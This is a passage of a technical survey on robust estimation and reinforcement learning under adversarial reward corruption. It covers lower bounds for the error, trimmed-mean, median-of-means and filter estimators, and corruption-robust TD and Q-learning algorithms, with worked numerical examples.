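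where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities in the two worlds. Maity and Mitra now apply the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, by which the right-hand side is at least ½·e^(−KL). Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of the whole data set. It is zero for every T, because the observed rewards have the same distribution in both worlds. The two probabilities of a miss therefore add up to at least 1/2, and one of them is at least 1/4.

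Since 1−ε is less than one, B/2 is larger than σ√ε/8. So in one of the worlds, the error in the mean exceeds σ√ε/8 with probability at least 1/4. If an estimator of Q* did better than σ√ε/(8(1−γ)), multiplying its estimate by 1−γ would give an estimate of the mean that contradicts this bound.

### Where the constants come from

The probability bound of 1/4 can be raised to 1/2. The 1/4 comes from the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which also covers distributions that differ. Here the distributions are identical, so the probabilities of A and "not A" add up to 1, and one of the two misses has probability at least 1/2.

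Maity and Mitra's 2025 proof gets the probability 1/2 from a coupling. Because the observed rewards have the same distribution in both worlds, the proof can use the same sequence of observed rewards for both. An estimator then gives the same answer in both worlds. No number is within B/2 of both +B and −B, so in every run the estimator misses by more than B/2 in at least one world. It must therefore miss in at least half of the runs in one of the two worlds.

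The constant of 1/8 is also lower than the best possible constant, which is about 1 for small ε. Half of the gap between the means is B, but both proofs count only errors above B/2, and this loses a factor of two. The other factor of four comes from the adversary's use of its budget. A quarter of the fake rewards would be enough to balance the true outliers with false ones on the other side. The remaining three quarters have the same distribution in both worlds and disguise nothing. For σ = 1, ε = 1% and γ = 0.99, the bounds compare as follows:

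| Argument | Error in the value | Probability at least |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning theorem | 1.25 | 1/4 |
| Temporal-difference theorem | 1.25 | 1/2 |
| Same rewards, counting errors of half the gap | 2.53 | 1/2 |
| Strongest pair for Huber contamination | 10.1 | 1/2 |

With the weaker pair, the learner cannot even detect that there has been any corruption. The observed rewards are 0 in 99% of cases and +10 or −10 in 0.5% each, so their variance is exactly 1, the permitted maximum, and the data are also consistent with uncorrupted rewards that have a mean of zero. With the strongest pair, the observed variance is 2.0, which exceeds the maximum and so reveals the corruption.

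### Seeing every state and action

In Q-learning, the learner usually sees only the reward for the action it has just taken in its current state at each step, and it may seldom visit some states. Maity and Mitra proved their lower bound for the synchronous model so that it would not depend on this lack of information. In that model, the learner receives a reward and a next state for every state and action at every step. A single coin toss per step decides whether the rewards are true or supplied by the adversary.

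A learner with the full table can imitate one who moves through the process in the ordinary way by ignoring all but one entry at each step. Any limit on how well the learner with the full table can do therefore also applies to the ordinary learner.

The extra data do not help, because the proof holds for every T and the learner sees the same distribution in both worlds however many samples it gets. In the one-state process, the full table has a single entry, so the two arrangements coincide. In a larger process, seeing every entry makes the samples for each state and action accumulate faster, but this only reduces sampling noise.

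Noise in the rewards, however, is essential. Suppose that an action in a given state always gives the same reward unless the adversary interferes. Because ε is below one half, most observations are true once the learner has enough data, so the median of the observed rewards is exactly the true reward. As Maity and Mitra point out, this does not contradict their theorem, because σ is then zero and so is the bound. Here σ measures only the noise in a reward given the state and action. Random transitions can make the total future reward vary widely, but if the learner sees the true next states and the rewards have no noise, corrupted rewards cause no lasting error.

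### Squared error and ordinary error

The abstract of the 2025 paper describes the effect of corruption as "a small O(ε) term", whereas its lower bound contains √ε. Both are correct because the abstract's term comes from the algorithm's guarantee, which bounds the average squared distance from the target. The corruption term in that guarantee is of order ε/(1−γ)², ignoring the variance and some factors that depend on the process. Its square root is of order √ε/(1−γ), which is consistent with the lower bound.

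The lower bound also translates in the other direction. Let v be the size of the two possible values in the strongest pair, so that the truth is +v or −v. For any estimate x,

(x − v)² + (x + v)² = 2x² + 2v² ≥ 2v²

The average squared error is therefore at least v² in one of the two cases. With σ = 1, ε = 1% and γ = 0.99, v is 10.1 and v² is 102. Reducing ε to 0.01% lowers the bound on the squared error about a hundredfold, to about 1, but lowers the bound on the ordinary error only about tenfold, to 1.0.

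Units help to tell an error from a squared error in other papers. If rewards are in dollars, σ is in dollars too, so a term such as σ²ε/(1−γ)² is in squared dollars and must describe a squared error. With σ = 1 and 1% corruption, a reader who mistook it for an ordinary error would be off by a factor of ten, underestimating the effect at a horizon of 1 and overestimating it at a horizon of 100.

### An "inevitable" O(ε)

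The abstract of an earlier paper, *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024), also describes an error bound with a "small inevitable O(ε) error term". But the corruption term in the paper's theorem is of order r̄√ε/(1−γ), where r̄ is a known limit on the size of the rewards. The theorem bounds the largest unsquared error over all states and actions, so squaring does not explain the difference, and the abstract makes the guarantee look better than it is.

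Maity and Mitra also do not prove that the term is unavoidable. They conjecture that it is, based on the process with one state and one action, where learning Q* amounts to estimating a mean, and they leave lower bounds to future work. The theorems of 2025 and 2026 proved such bounds for rewards with bounded variance.

However, a term of order √ε is avoidable for the bounded rewards in the main part of the 2024 paper. The lower-bound construction requires rare rewards of size σ/√ε, which exceed any fixed limit r̄ when ε is small. A learner who knows r̄ can clip every observed reward to the range from −r̄ to r̄. Changing 1% of the samples then moves their average by at most 0.02r̄. Maity and Mitra proved in their 2026 paper on batching that this kind of clipping reduces the corruption error in a mean to order ε. An error of that order remains because an adversary can hide a difference of about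 ε in how often the rewards r̄ and −r̄ occur. The abstract's phrase is therefore correct about the unavoidable error for bounded rewards, but not about the algorithm's guarantee. The 2024 paper also extends its result to unbounded rewards with bounded variance, for which the √ε term is unavoidable.

### What a single state leaves out

A process that always returns to the same state has no transitions to learn, so the two theorems cover only the error that false rewards can cause. They give no bound for an adversary who also falsifies the observed next state.

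They also do not show how the error grows with the number of states when it is measured as a Euclidean distance, as in the 2025 theorem. If each of 100 states has the same ambiguous rewards as in the trading example, all 100 values are +10.1 in one case and −10.1 in the other. The unavoidable distance is then 101, which is larger than for one state by a factor of √100 that the one-state proof does not include.

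The 2025 upper bound grows as the least-visited state becomes rarer, and Maity and Mitra acknowledge that they have no lower bound showing that this growth is necessary. Under Huber contamination, there is reason to doubt that one exists for the largest error. The coin toss corrupts a fraction ε of the samples from every state, so a rare state takes longer to learn but ends up with no greater bias. In their paper on batching, Maity and Mitra support this for Q* with an algorithm whose corruption term does not depend on how often the learner visits each state, provided that the adversary corrupts only rewards.

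An adversary who can choose which samples to corrupt is more dangerous, because it can concentrate all the corruption on one rare state. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this idea to prove a lower bound for learners who must choose a policy from a fixed data set. The process is a tree with S states and A actions, in which the learner starts at the root and stays at a leaf once it gets there. At least one state-action pair gets at most 1/(SA) of the data. This pair occasionally gives a reward in one version of the process and never does in the other. The adversary can make the two versions look the same by erasing those few rewards. With 100 state-action pairs and ε = 0.1%, it can corrupt 10% of the rare pair's samples.

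The resulting loss is of order HSAε, where H is the number of steps in an episode. It is proportional to ε rather than √ε because the hidden reward becomes rarer but not larger as ε shrinks. If only the variance of the rewards were limited, the same concentration of corruption would raise the unavoidable error in a value to order σ√(SAε)/(1−γ), as long as SAε stays below one half. In the example with 100 combinations, this error is ten times the one-state bound.

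A process with one action has only one policy, so Q* is the value function and a wrong estimate cannot lead to a bad decision. Having a choice of actions can also narrow the range of possible values. Suppose the owner of the trading strategy may sit out any day for a guaranteed payoff of zero. If the strategy makes money, trading today and acting optimally afterwards is still worth 10.1. If it loses money, the owner trades once, loses 0.101 on average and then stops. The two possible values of Q* for trading now differ by 10.2, about half the gap of 20.2 when the owner has to trade every day.

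## Estimators of a mean that reach the square-root rate

The midpoint method in the proof for a mean reaches the limit exactly, but it needs unlimited data and an infinite list of distributions. To settle the rate for real data sets, we need estimators that a computer can run on a finite sample and whose error is at most a constant times σ√ε plus ordinary sampling noise. In one dimension, the trimmed mean and the median of means are two simple methods that achieve this. In many dimensions, applying either one to each coordinate separately gives an error that grows with the number of coordinates. A newer method, the filter, avoids this growth.

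### The trimmed mean

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, analysed a version of the trimmed mean under strong contamination. It works as follows for a sample of size n = 2N:

1. Split the sample into two halves of N values each.
2. Choose an acceptable probability of failure δ, and set t = 8ε + 12·log(4/δ)/N.
3. Sort the first half. The lower cut-off is the value with a share t of this half below it, and the upper cut-off is the value with a share t above it.
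4. In the second half, pull every value beyond a cut-off in to that cut-off. The average of the resulting N values is the estimate.

With 20,000 samples, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, t is about 8.5%, so the cut-offs are roughly the 853rd value from each end of the sorted first half. If the adversary put all its fakes into that half, they would make up 2ε of it. Since t is at least 8ε, at least three quarters of the values beyond each cut-off would still be genuine, which limits how far the adversary can move the cut-offs.

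One of the two sources of the remaining error from corruption is that clipping shortens the genuine tails. Let p be the probability that a clean value lies beyond a given cut-off. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, values with total probability p contribute at most about σ√p to the mean, so clipping them shifts the mean by at most about that much. The shifts at the two ends have opposite signs and partly cancel.

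The other source of error is the fakes, which remain at or between the cut-offs after clipping. By Chebyshev's inequality, a value that clean data exceed with probability p lies at most σ/√p above the mean, and the same bound holds below it. The cut-offs are therefore at most 2σ/√p apart, so replacing a clean value with a fake changes the clipped value by at most that much. Fakes replace a share ε of the data, so they shift the average by at most 2εσ/√p.

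When p is a fixed multiple of ε, both errors are of order σ√ε. A much smaller p would let the fakes lie too far from the mean, and a much larger one would clip too much of the genuine tail. For example, suppose σ = 1, ε = 1%, data are unlimited, so splitting is unnecessary, and 3% of the observed values are clipped at each end. Because the adversary controls only 1% of the data, between 2% and 4% of clean values lie beyond each cut-off. Clipping them shifts the mean by at most about √0.04 = 0.20. Each cut-off is at most 1/√0.02 = 7.1 from the mean, so the two are at most 14.1 apart and the fakes shift the average by at most 0.01 × 14.1 = 0.14. The total error is at most about 0.34, compared with an unavoidable error of 0.143 under strong contamination.

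A finite sample adds noise. Because the cut-offs come from the first half, they do not depend on the clean values in the second half, and the average of those values after clipping is rarely far from its expected value. Lugosi and Mendelson's full bound has the same form as the one for Huber contamination in the introduction. With probability at least 1−δ,

|estimate − true mean| ≤ C·σ·( √ε + √(log(1/δ)/n) )

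Together with the two-point lower bound, this settles the rate for a mean with bounded variance.

The trimmed mean also helps with uncorrupted data. If we assume only that the variance is bounded, the plain average guarantees an error of order σ/√(δn), where δ is the failure probability. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.1%, that is 0.32σ, because rare genuine outliers sometimes distort the average. The corresponding term for the trimmed mean is about 0.03σ.

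In Lugosi and Mendelson's lower bound, the adversary pulls in the largest genuine values instead of adding outliers, and the result is indistinguishable from a clean sample with a shorter tail. They found it "rather surprising" that, up to constants, the worst case is either this attack or no corruption at all.

### The median of means

The median-of-means estimator splits the sample at random into k equal groups, averages each group and returns the median of the averages. With one group it is the ordinary average, which a single corrupted sample can ruin. With n groups it is the ordinary median, which can lie almost one σ from the mean even in clean data if the distribution is skewed. The number of groups therefore has to lie between these extremes.

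The median-of-means estimator splits the n samples into groups and takes the median of the group averages. With 4εn groups of 1/(4ε) samples each, an adversary who corrupts εn samples can spoil at most a quarter of the groups, because each corrupted sample affects only its own group. The median therefore stays between the first and third quartiles of the uncorrupted averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, each uncorrupted average has at most a one-in-four chance of lying more than two standard deviations above the mean, and the same bound holds below it. With enough groups, both quartiles therefore lie within about two standard deviations of the mean. The standard deviation of a group average is σ divided by the square root of the group size, or 2σ√ε, so the error is at most about 4σ√ε.

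For σ = 1 and ε = 1%, each group has 25 samples, its average has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the error is at most about 0.4. Groups of 1/ε = 100 samples would be too large, because there would be one fake per group on average and the adversary could spoil every group.

de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, proved a bound for finite samples of the same form as the one for the trimmed mean. It covers strong contamination with ε up to 40%. They also found a drawback. With the number of groups chosen for this worst case, the adversary can force an error of order σ√ε for every clean distribution with a finite third moment, including the normal distribution.

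Suppose the clean data are normal with σ = 1, and 1% of the samples are huge positive fakes spread over a quarter of the groups. The median of the 25-sample averages then moves to about 0.09 above the mean, the point that a third of the clean averages exceed. The trimmed mean with 3% cut-offs is off by about 0.025, because the thin tails of normal data put the cut-offs close to the centre. The trimmed mean becomes more accurate on well-behaved data with the same settings, whereas the median of means needs a different number of groups.

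### Earlier results on corrupted data

*Learning from MOM's principles* (2017) showed that, for independent samples, estimators built on medians of means tolerate a limited number of arbitrary outliers. In *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, Lecué and Lerasle (2017) proved that beyond this number the squared error of such estimators is of the order of the number of outliers divided by the number of observations. This ratio is ε, so the error itself is of order √ε. Maity and Mitra, who used the median of means in their 2025 paper on value functions, wrote that its robustness to adversarial noise "is new", but these earlier results had already established it for independent samples.

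Minsker (2018), in *Uniform bounds for robust mean estimators*, considered an adversary who inspects the data before adding outliers. His estimator splits the data into more than twice as many groups as there are outliers and takes a smoothed median of the group means. He assumed slightly more than a bounded variance and obtained the best possible rate in ε, which approaches √ε as the extra assumption weakens.

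The closest precedent is *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers* (Laforgue, Staerman and Clémençon, 2020), which analyses the plain median of means when the clean data have bounded variance and outliers make up any share of the sample below one half. Its bound has the form σ√(log(1/δ)/n), times a factor that depends on ε, and holds only for very small failure probabilities δ. For one choice of the number of groups, δ must be at most about e^(−εn/4). De Juan and Mazuelas concluded that earlier work of this kind did not cover large samples, in which corruption dominates.

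However, a guarantee that holds with a tiny failure probability also holds at any larger one. At δ = e^(−εn/4), the ratio log(1/δ)/n equals ε/4, so Laforgue and colleagues' bound is of order σ√ε for every large sample. They also explained that the error stops shrinking because the groups cannot keep growing when the number of outliers is proportional to n. Once the number of outliers is fixed, their model covers Huber contamination, which Maity and Mitra use. De Juan and Mazuelas's result allows a stronger adversary, who can also choose which genuine samples to delete.

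Maity and Mitra's theorem extends the result to samples from a Markov chain, where each state depends on the one before. Their estimator keeps only every τ-th sample, with τ large enough to make the remaining samples nearly independent, and then takes the median of means. Discarding samples increases the sampling noise by a factor of about √τ but does not change the √ε term.

### When corruption outweighs noise

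According to de Juan and Mazuelas, the corruption term is the larger of the two once

n ≥ log(2/δ)/ε

Multiplying both sides by ε gives a condition on the number of fakes, εn ≥ log(2/δ). At 95% confidence, log(2/δ) is 3.7, so corruption dominates once there are about four fakes. A failure probability of one in a million raises the threshold only to about 15 fakes.

If one sample in 1,000 is corrupted, the threshold at 95% confidence is about 3,700 samples. If σ = 1 and we ignore constants, increasing the sample from 100,000 to ten million would reduce the total error only from 0.038 to 0.032.

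### Constants

The proven constants are much worse than the rate suggests. For σ = 1, ε = 1%, strong contamination and unlimited data, the bounds compare as follows:

| Bound | Error |
|---|---|
| Lower bound for every estimator | 0.143 |
| Trimmed mean, 3% at each end, by the argument above | 0.34 |
| Median of means, groups of 25, by the argument above | 0.40 |
| Trimmed mean, Lugosi and Mendelson's stated bound | 2.8 |
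| Median of means, de Juan and Mazuelas's stated bound | 13.5 |

The last two figures come from proofs designed to establish the rate. Lugosi and Mendelson's bound is 10σ√t, which approaches 28σ√ε as the sample grows. De Juan and Mazuelas's constant is at least 135, and they state that minimising it was not their aim. Neither figure predicts the error in practice, and a bound of 13.5σ guarantees very little. The best known guarantee for clean data is far tighter. De Juan and Mazuelas cite an estimator by Lee and Valiant with a leading constant of √2.

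Estimators also differ in how much corruption their guarantees allow. De Juan and Mazuelas give a limit of 13% for the trimmed mean and 36% for Catoni's M-estimator. Catoni's estimator also has the √ε rate, but it reduces the influence of distant values instead of clipping them. The 13% limit looks too high for the version of the trimmed mean described above. Its lower cut-off lies below the upper one only if t is less than one half, and since t is at least 8ε, ε must be below 1/16, or about 6%.

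### Many dimensions

Suppose each sample is a vector of d numbers with variance at most σ² in every direction. Estimating each coordinate separately gives an error of order σ√ε per coordinate and up to order σ√(εd) in Euclidean distance. With σ = 1, ε = 1% and 1,000 coordinates, an error of 0.1 in every coordinate gives a distance of 3.2.

Lugosi and Mendelson removed the factor of √d by applying a trimmed mean in every direction, not just along the coordinate axes. Each direction yields a slab of space that should contain the true mean, and any point in the intersection of all the slabs can serve as the estimate. In the case considered here, its error is at most a constant times

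σ·( √(d/n) + √(log(1/δ)/n) + √ε )

The dimension d affects only the sampling noise, which is of order √(d/n) for n samples. With 1,000 coordinates and 1% corruption, this noise falls to the level of √ε at 100,000 samples. However, there are infinitely many directions, and the computing time for a direct implementation grows exponentially with d.

The filter needs to examine only one direction at a time. Diakonikolas and Kane explain this family of algorithms in their survey. A simple version works as follows:

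1. Compute the average of the data and find the direction in which their variance is largest.
2. If that variance is at most a fixed multiple of σ², say 9σ², return the average.
3. Otherwise, score each vector by its squared distance from the average along that direction. Delete vectors at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores and set so that the highest-scoring vector always goes. Then return to step 1.

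Corrupted samples that shift the average a long way also create a large variance in the direction of the shift. Suppose 1% of the vectors are corrupted and have the value +10 in each of 1,000 coordinates. They add only about 1 to the variance of any single coordinate. But they lie about 316 from the centre along the diagonal, so they add about 1,000 to the variance in that direction, which is at most 1 for clean data.

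The average that the filter returns is accurate by the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument that showed no pair of distributions does better. Let η be the total variation distance between the remaining data and the clean sample, and let Δ be the distance between their averages. Along the line through the two averages, the remaining data have a variance of at most 9σ² and the clean sample one of about σ² or less. The argument then gives

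Δ² ≤ η·( 2(9σ² + σ²) + Δ² ), and so Δ ≤ σ√(20η/(1−η))

If the filter deletes no more genuine vectors than there were fakes, η is at most about 2ε and Δ is at most about 6.3σ√ε. The number of coordinates does not appear in the bound on Δ because the inequality concerns only the direction in which the averages differ.

The filter must also not delete too many genuine vectors. It deletes only when the variance in some direction exceeds 9σ². Genuine vectors account for about σ² of this, plus the squared distance between the two averages along that direction, which the same inequality limits. For ε = 1%, genuine vectors contribute less than a fifth of the total score, so each round deletes, on average, more than four fakes for every genuine vector. Each round removes at least one vector, so there are at most n rounds. Finding the direction of largest variance is a standard computation, and the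 total time is polynomial in n and d.

This argument assumes a sample large enough for the clean vectors to have a variance of about σ² or less in every direction. Lugosi and Mendelson report that an efficient algorithm by Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues achieves an error of order σ√ε with probability 90%, using a sample of order (d/ε)·log d. Later, Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia proved that filtering, after a first step that averages samples in groups, also achieves the lowest possible sampling noise in polynomial time. So when the covariance is bounded, a fast algorithm can estimate the mean with an error of the same order as the unavoidable error.

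### When ε is unknown

The trimmed mean uses ε to set its cut-offs, and the median of means uses it to set the number of groups. An upper bound on ε is enough, but the guarantee then depends on that bound instead of the true ε. Someone who assumes 16% corruption to be safe, when the true figure is 1%, gets a guarantee four times weaker than the true figure would give.

*Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) gives a general method for when ε is unknown. It applies to any estimator that takes a guess β for the corruption fraction and has an error of at most f(β) when β is at least ε. The estimator may return anything when β is smaller than ε. The method runs the estimator for a series of guesses and draws an interval of radius f(β) around each result. Starting from the largest guess, it adds intervals as long as they all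 have a point in common, then returns any common point.

For example, let f(β) = 4√β, and let the true mean be 0 and the true ε be 1%:

| Guess (β) | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.9 | −0.7 to 2.5 |
| 4% | 0.5 | −0.3 to 1.3 |
| 1% | −0.2 | −0.6 to 0.2 |
| 0.25% | 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.2 |

The first three intervals overlap between −0.3 and 0.2, and the fourth lies elsewhere, so the method returns a point between −0.3 and 0.2.

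The first three intervals must overlap because each contains the true mean, so the procedure always includes the interval for the true ε before it stops. The returned point and the true mean both lie in that interval, so they are at most 2f(ε) = 0.8 apart. Smaller guesses can only narrow the choice. Jain and colleagues proved that no method of combining the estimates can guarantee a factor below 2. In many dimensions, finding a common point of several balls can be hard, so they also give a version that only compares pairs of estimates and has a factor of 3.

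The guesses need not include the true ε. If each guess is the previous one divided by 1.1, one of them exceeds ε by at most 10%, which adds about 5% to an error proportional to √ε. Covering the range from 50% down to 0.01% takes about 90 runs.

The method requires knowing f instead of ε. For a mean with bounded variance, f(β) is Cσ√β, so the statistician must know a bound on σ. For that case in one dimension, Jain and colleagues also describe a direct method, which repeatedly removes the sample farthest from the average until the variance of the rest falls to a fixed multiple of σ². The filter's stopping rule also uses σ and not ε. The trimmed mean and the median of means need ε but not σ.

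An estimator cannot achieve the rate σ√ε without a bound on either the standard deviation σ of the clean values or the corrupted fraction ε. Suppose 90% of the observed values are 0 and 10% are 21. If all of them are genuine, ε is zero and the mean is 2.1. If every clean value is 0 and the 21s are fake, σ and the mean are both zero. Since σ√ε is zero in both cases, an estimator with an error of at most Cσ√ε, for some constant C, would have to return both 2.1 and 0 for the same data. Allowing a fixed margin of error does not help, because the adversary can replace 21 with a larger number to move the two means further apart. For learners who must choose a policy from a fixed data set, not knowing ε can be an obstacle even when the size of the noise is known.

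## Learning algorithms that reach the bound for value functions

The usual algorithms for learning value functions average rewards, so an adversary who corrupts any positive fraction ε of the samples can shift their results arbitrarily far. Maity and Mitra replaced the raw rewards with robust estimates in three algorithms, called Robust-TD, Robust Async-Q and BR-Async-Q. All three have corruption errors of order √ε, but their error bounds depend differently on rarely visited states and actions. Only the bound for BR-Async-Q matches the order of the lower bound in every respect.

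### How an adversary steers temporal-difference learning

When a process has too many states for a table, temporal-difference learning describes each state s by a short list of K numbers, its feature vector φ(s). It approximates the value of the state by the weighted sum φ(s)·θ and adjusts the weights θ after every step:

θ ← θ + α·( r + γφ(s′)·θ − φ(s)·θ )·φ(s)

Here r is the observed reward, s′ is the next state, and α is a small step size. With true rewards and suitably shrinking step sizes, the weights converge to a limit θ*.

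Theorem 1 of Maity and Mitra's 2025 paper gives the limit under corruption. To isolate the adversary's effect, the theorem assumes that the true rewards have no noise. With probability ε, the learner receives a false reward C(s) instead of the true one. The weights then converge to

(1−ε)θ* + ε·(−Ā⁻¹ΦᵀDC)

where the rows of Φ are the feature vectors, D contains the long-run frequencies of the states on its diagonal, C lists the false rewards and Ā = ΦᵀD(γP−I)Φ, with P for the transition probabilities. The expression in brackets is the limit that the algorithm would reach if every reward were false. Since the adversary chooses C freely, it can make the whole sum equal to any weight vector it wants.

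For example, the worn machine from the introduction earns 4 a day under "always run" and is worth 40 at γ = 0.9. To make the learner value it at −1,000, an adversary with ε = 0.1% must lower the average observed reward to −100, which it can do by reporting a loss of about 104,000 on one day in a thousand. With a smaller ε, the adversary can do the same by reporting larger losses.

Without noise, the median of the observed rewards in each state is exactly the true reward, so the data contain enough information to reduce the error to zero.

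Ordinary Q-learning fails in the same way. Maity and Mitra showed in 2024 that it converges to the Q* of a process whose mean rewards are the corrupted averages. In one case of their example, one action always gives a reward of exactly 1 and the other exactly −1. With ε = 1%, false rewards of −299 for the first action and +299 for the second change the averages to −2 and +2, so Q-learning learns a higher value for the worse action.

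### Robust-TD

Rewards enter the temporal-difference update only through the product rφ(s). Robust-TD replaces this product with a robust estimate of its long-run average, b = Σ π(s)R(s)φ(s), where π(s) is the frequency of state s. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. For each of the K features, it lists the feature's value times the observed reward for every step so far.
2. It keeps every τ-th entry of each list and takes the median of means. The K results form the estimate of b.
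3. If the length of this vector exceeds a threshold, the algorithm sets the estimate to zero.
4. It updates the weights with the estimate in place of rφ(s).

Maity and Mitra considered two simpler designs. Estimating the mean reward of each state separately would require storing one estimate per state, which features are meant to avoid. A robust average of all rewards would need little memory, but it would estimate Σ π(s)R(s), which is not the quantity in the update.

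The threshold limits the error when the median of means fails. The median of means is accurate only with high probability, and its error can be arbitrarily large when it fails, so even a tiny chance of failure could make the average squared error infinite. The threshold equals a known bound on the size of b plus the estimation error that the theory allows at that point. With high probability, it has no effect after an initial waiting period.

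After T steps, the average squared distance between the weights and θ* is at most a noise term of order 1/T, ignoring logarithms, plus a corruption term of order

ε·σ₁²·K / (ω²(1−γ)²)

where σ₁ is the largest of 1, the bound on the mean rewards and the bound on the standard deviation of their noise. The number ω measures how well the visited states cover the features. With one feature per state, it is the frequency of the least-visited state. Taking the square root gives an ordinary error of order σ₁√(Kε)/(ω(1−γ)), which has the same dependence on ε and γ as the lower bound.

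The factor 1/ω can make the error bound too large to be useful. With 100 equally frequent states, a separate feature for each state, and ε = 1%, the theorem's settings put at most eight samples in each group. A group then has only about an 8% chance of including a given state, so over 90% of the group averages for that state are zero, and so is their median. Robust-TD therefore assigns every state a value of zero, whatever the rewards. The theorem still holds, because its bound in this case is larger than any possible value function. The problem disappears when ε is small enough, because the groups are then larger, and it is less severe for features that are non-zero in many states.

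### Robust Async-Q

The algorithm in Maity and Mitra's 2026 conference paper learns Q*, using a table with one entry for each state and action. It is asynchronous, which means that each step provides data on only one state-action pair. Let λ be the long-run frequency of the least-visited pair. At each step, Robust Async-Q does the following:

1. It adds the observed reward to a list for the current state and action.
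2. It computes the trimmed mean of that list.
3. If the result is larger in size than a threshold, the algorithm replaces it with zero.
4. It performs the usual Q-learning update for this pair, with the result in place of the reward.

The threshold is zero during an initial waiting period of order 1/λ, up to logarithmic factors, so the algorithm ignores all rewards in that period. For 100 equally frequent pairs, a million steps and 95% confidence, the formula gives a wait of about 134,000 steps. After that, the threshold is the largest plausible mean reward plus an allowance for estimation error, which shrinks as data accumulate.

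With probability at least 1−δ, the largest error in the table is at most a noise term that vanishes as T grows, plus a corruption term of order

σ√ε / (λ(1−γ))

The theorem as stated has the larger of σ and the bound on the mean rewards in place of σ, but its proof gives σ alone. The lower bound is of order σ√ε/(1−γ), so the upper bound is larger by a factor of 1/λ. With σ = 1, ε = 1%, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1%, the upper bound is 100 and the lower bound is 1, ignoring constants. If mean rewards lie between −1 and 1, every entry of Q* lies between −10 and 10, so the upper bound gives no information.

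### Where the factor 1/λ comes from

Maity and Mitra explain the factor by saying that poisoned data make the mean reward of the least-visited pair harder to estimate. But Huber's model corrupts every pair's rewards with the same probability, so with enough data the bias is no larger for a rarely visited pair.

The factor comes from how the proof bounds the error in a table entry. This error includes a weighted sum of past errors in the reward estimates, where the error from j steps ago has weight α(1−αλ)ʲ. The weights add up to 1/λ. The proof multiplies this total by the largest reward-estimate error, which is of order σ√ε, as if the learner had visited the pair at every step. But the learner visits the least-frequent pair on a share λ of the steps, and the other steps contribute nothing to its entry. Counting only the visits multiplies the sum by about λ and leaves an error of order σ√ε.

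This more exact count is an unpublished derivation. It indicates that Robust Async-Q itself has a corruption error of order σ√ε/(1−γ) when the samples are independent and there is enough data.

### BR-Async-Q

Maity and Mitra removed the factor with a different algorithm in July 2026. BR-Async-Q divides the T steps into batches and leaves the table unchanged within each batch. For every state-action pair, it collects two lists. One contains the observed rewards, and the other contains the table's value of the best action in each observed next state. At the end of the batch, the algorithm

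1. takes the trimmed mean of the rewards and pulls it in to a threshold if it is too large,
2. averages the next-state values, and
3. moves every entry of the table about halfway towards the estimated reward plus γ times the average next-state value.

The number of batches is 2·log(T)/(1−γ), rounded up. For γ = 0.9 and 100 million steps, the algorithm updates the table only 369 times, whereas Robust Async-Q updates one entry at every step. Each batch has about 271,000 steps. With λ = 1%, the least-visited pair gets about 2,700 samples per batch on average.

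Because every entry changes at the end of every batch, visit frequencies no longer affect how errors accumulate. Let e be the largest error in the table, and let Δ bound the error in the estimated targets. One update with step size α gives

new e ≤ (1 − α(1−γ))·e + αΔ

Repeating this brings e down to at most about Δ/(1−γ), with no factor of 1/λ. When the adversary corrupts only rewards, the part of Δ due to corruption is of order σ√ε, so the final corruption error is of order σ√ε/(1−γ), which matches the lower bound.

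The frequency λ still affects the error from noise, because a rarely visited pair has fewer samples per batch. This error is of order 1/√(λT), ignoring logarithms and the horizon, and vanishes with more data. The corresponding bound for Robust Async-Q is larger by a factor of 1/λ. Maity and Mitra attribute both improvements to the lower variance of updates that use a whole batch.

The error guarantee matches the lower bound only up to a constant factor. In the conference paper, Maity and Mitra put the constant for their trimmed mean at about 100. With σ = 1 and ε = 1%, the error in a mean reward is therefore guaranteed only to be at most about 10, while the unavoidable error is 0.101.

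### An adversary who chooses when to strike

The result for BR-Async-Q depends on Huber contamination. Maity and Mitra point out that the adversary in this model chooses what to inject but not when. A strong adversary, which also chooses when, can concentrate all its corruption on a rarely visited state-action pair.

The following calculation of the damage is a derivation from the results for a mean, not a published theorem. Suppose a process has one state and two actions, A and B. While collecting data, the learner chooses B with frequency λ. After T steps, there are about λT rewards for B, and the adversary may alter εT rewards in total. If it alters only rewards for B, it corrupts a share ε/λ of them. Putting this share into the formula for strong contamination shows that the adversary can hide whether the mean reward of B is +m or −m, where

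m = σ√( 2ε/(λ−2ε) )

Let action A always pay exactly −m. Then B is never worse than A, and the best policy can choose B every day, however rarely the learner tried it. The value of B is therefore +m/(1−γ) or −m/(1−γ), and no estimator can guarantee an error below m/(1−γ). For σ = 1, ε = 1% and γ = 0.99, this gives:

| Frequency of action B (λ) | Share of its rewards corrupted | Unavoidable error in its value |
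|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 20.4 |
| 10% | 10% | 50 |
| 4% | 25% | 100 |
| 2% | 50% | no finite limit |

Under Huber contamination, the strongest pair of distributions forces an error of 10.1 in every row. (If the learner knows a bound on the mean rewards, the error in the last row is finite too.)

For small ε/λ, the error is of order σ√(ε/λ)/(1−γ). A learner with enough data could match this order by using a trimmed mean at each pair, set to tolerate a corrupted share of ε/λ. The error that even a strong adversary can force therefore includes a factor of only 1/√λ, smaller than the 1/λ in the bound for Robust Async-Q.

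BR-Async-Q in its published form does not withstand this attack. With enough data, its trimmed mean clips about 12ε of the samples at each end. When λ is below 1/12, the corrupted share ε/λ exceeds 12ε, so the adversary can set a cut-off at any value. Only the threshold on the reward estimate then limits the error.

A strong adversary has no such advantage if every round provides a reward for every state-action pair. Maity and Mitra's 2024 algorithm works in that setting. The adversary may corrupt all the rewards in a fraction ε of the rounds, so at most a fraction ε of any pair's rewards are false, and the error bound contains no factor of 1/λ.

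### False reports of the next state

BR-Async-Q also tolerates false reports of where an action led. Let ε_R be the probability of a false reward and ε_S the probability of a false next state. Ignoring constants and the size of the rewards, Maity and Mitra bound the corruption error by the larger of

√ε_R / (1−γ) and ε_S / (1−γ)²

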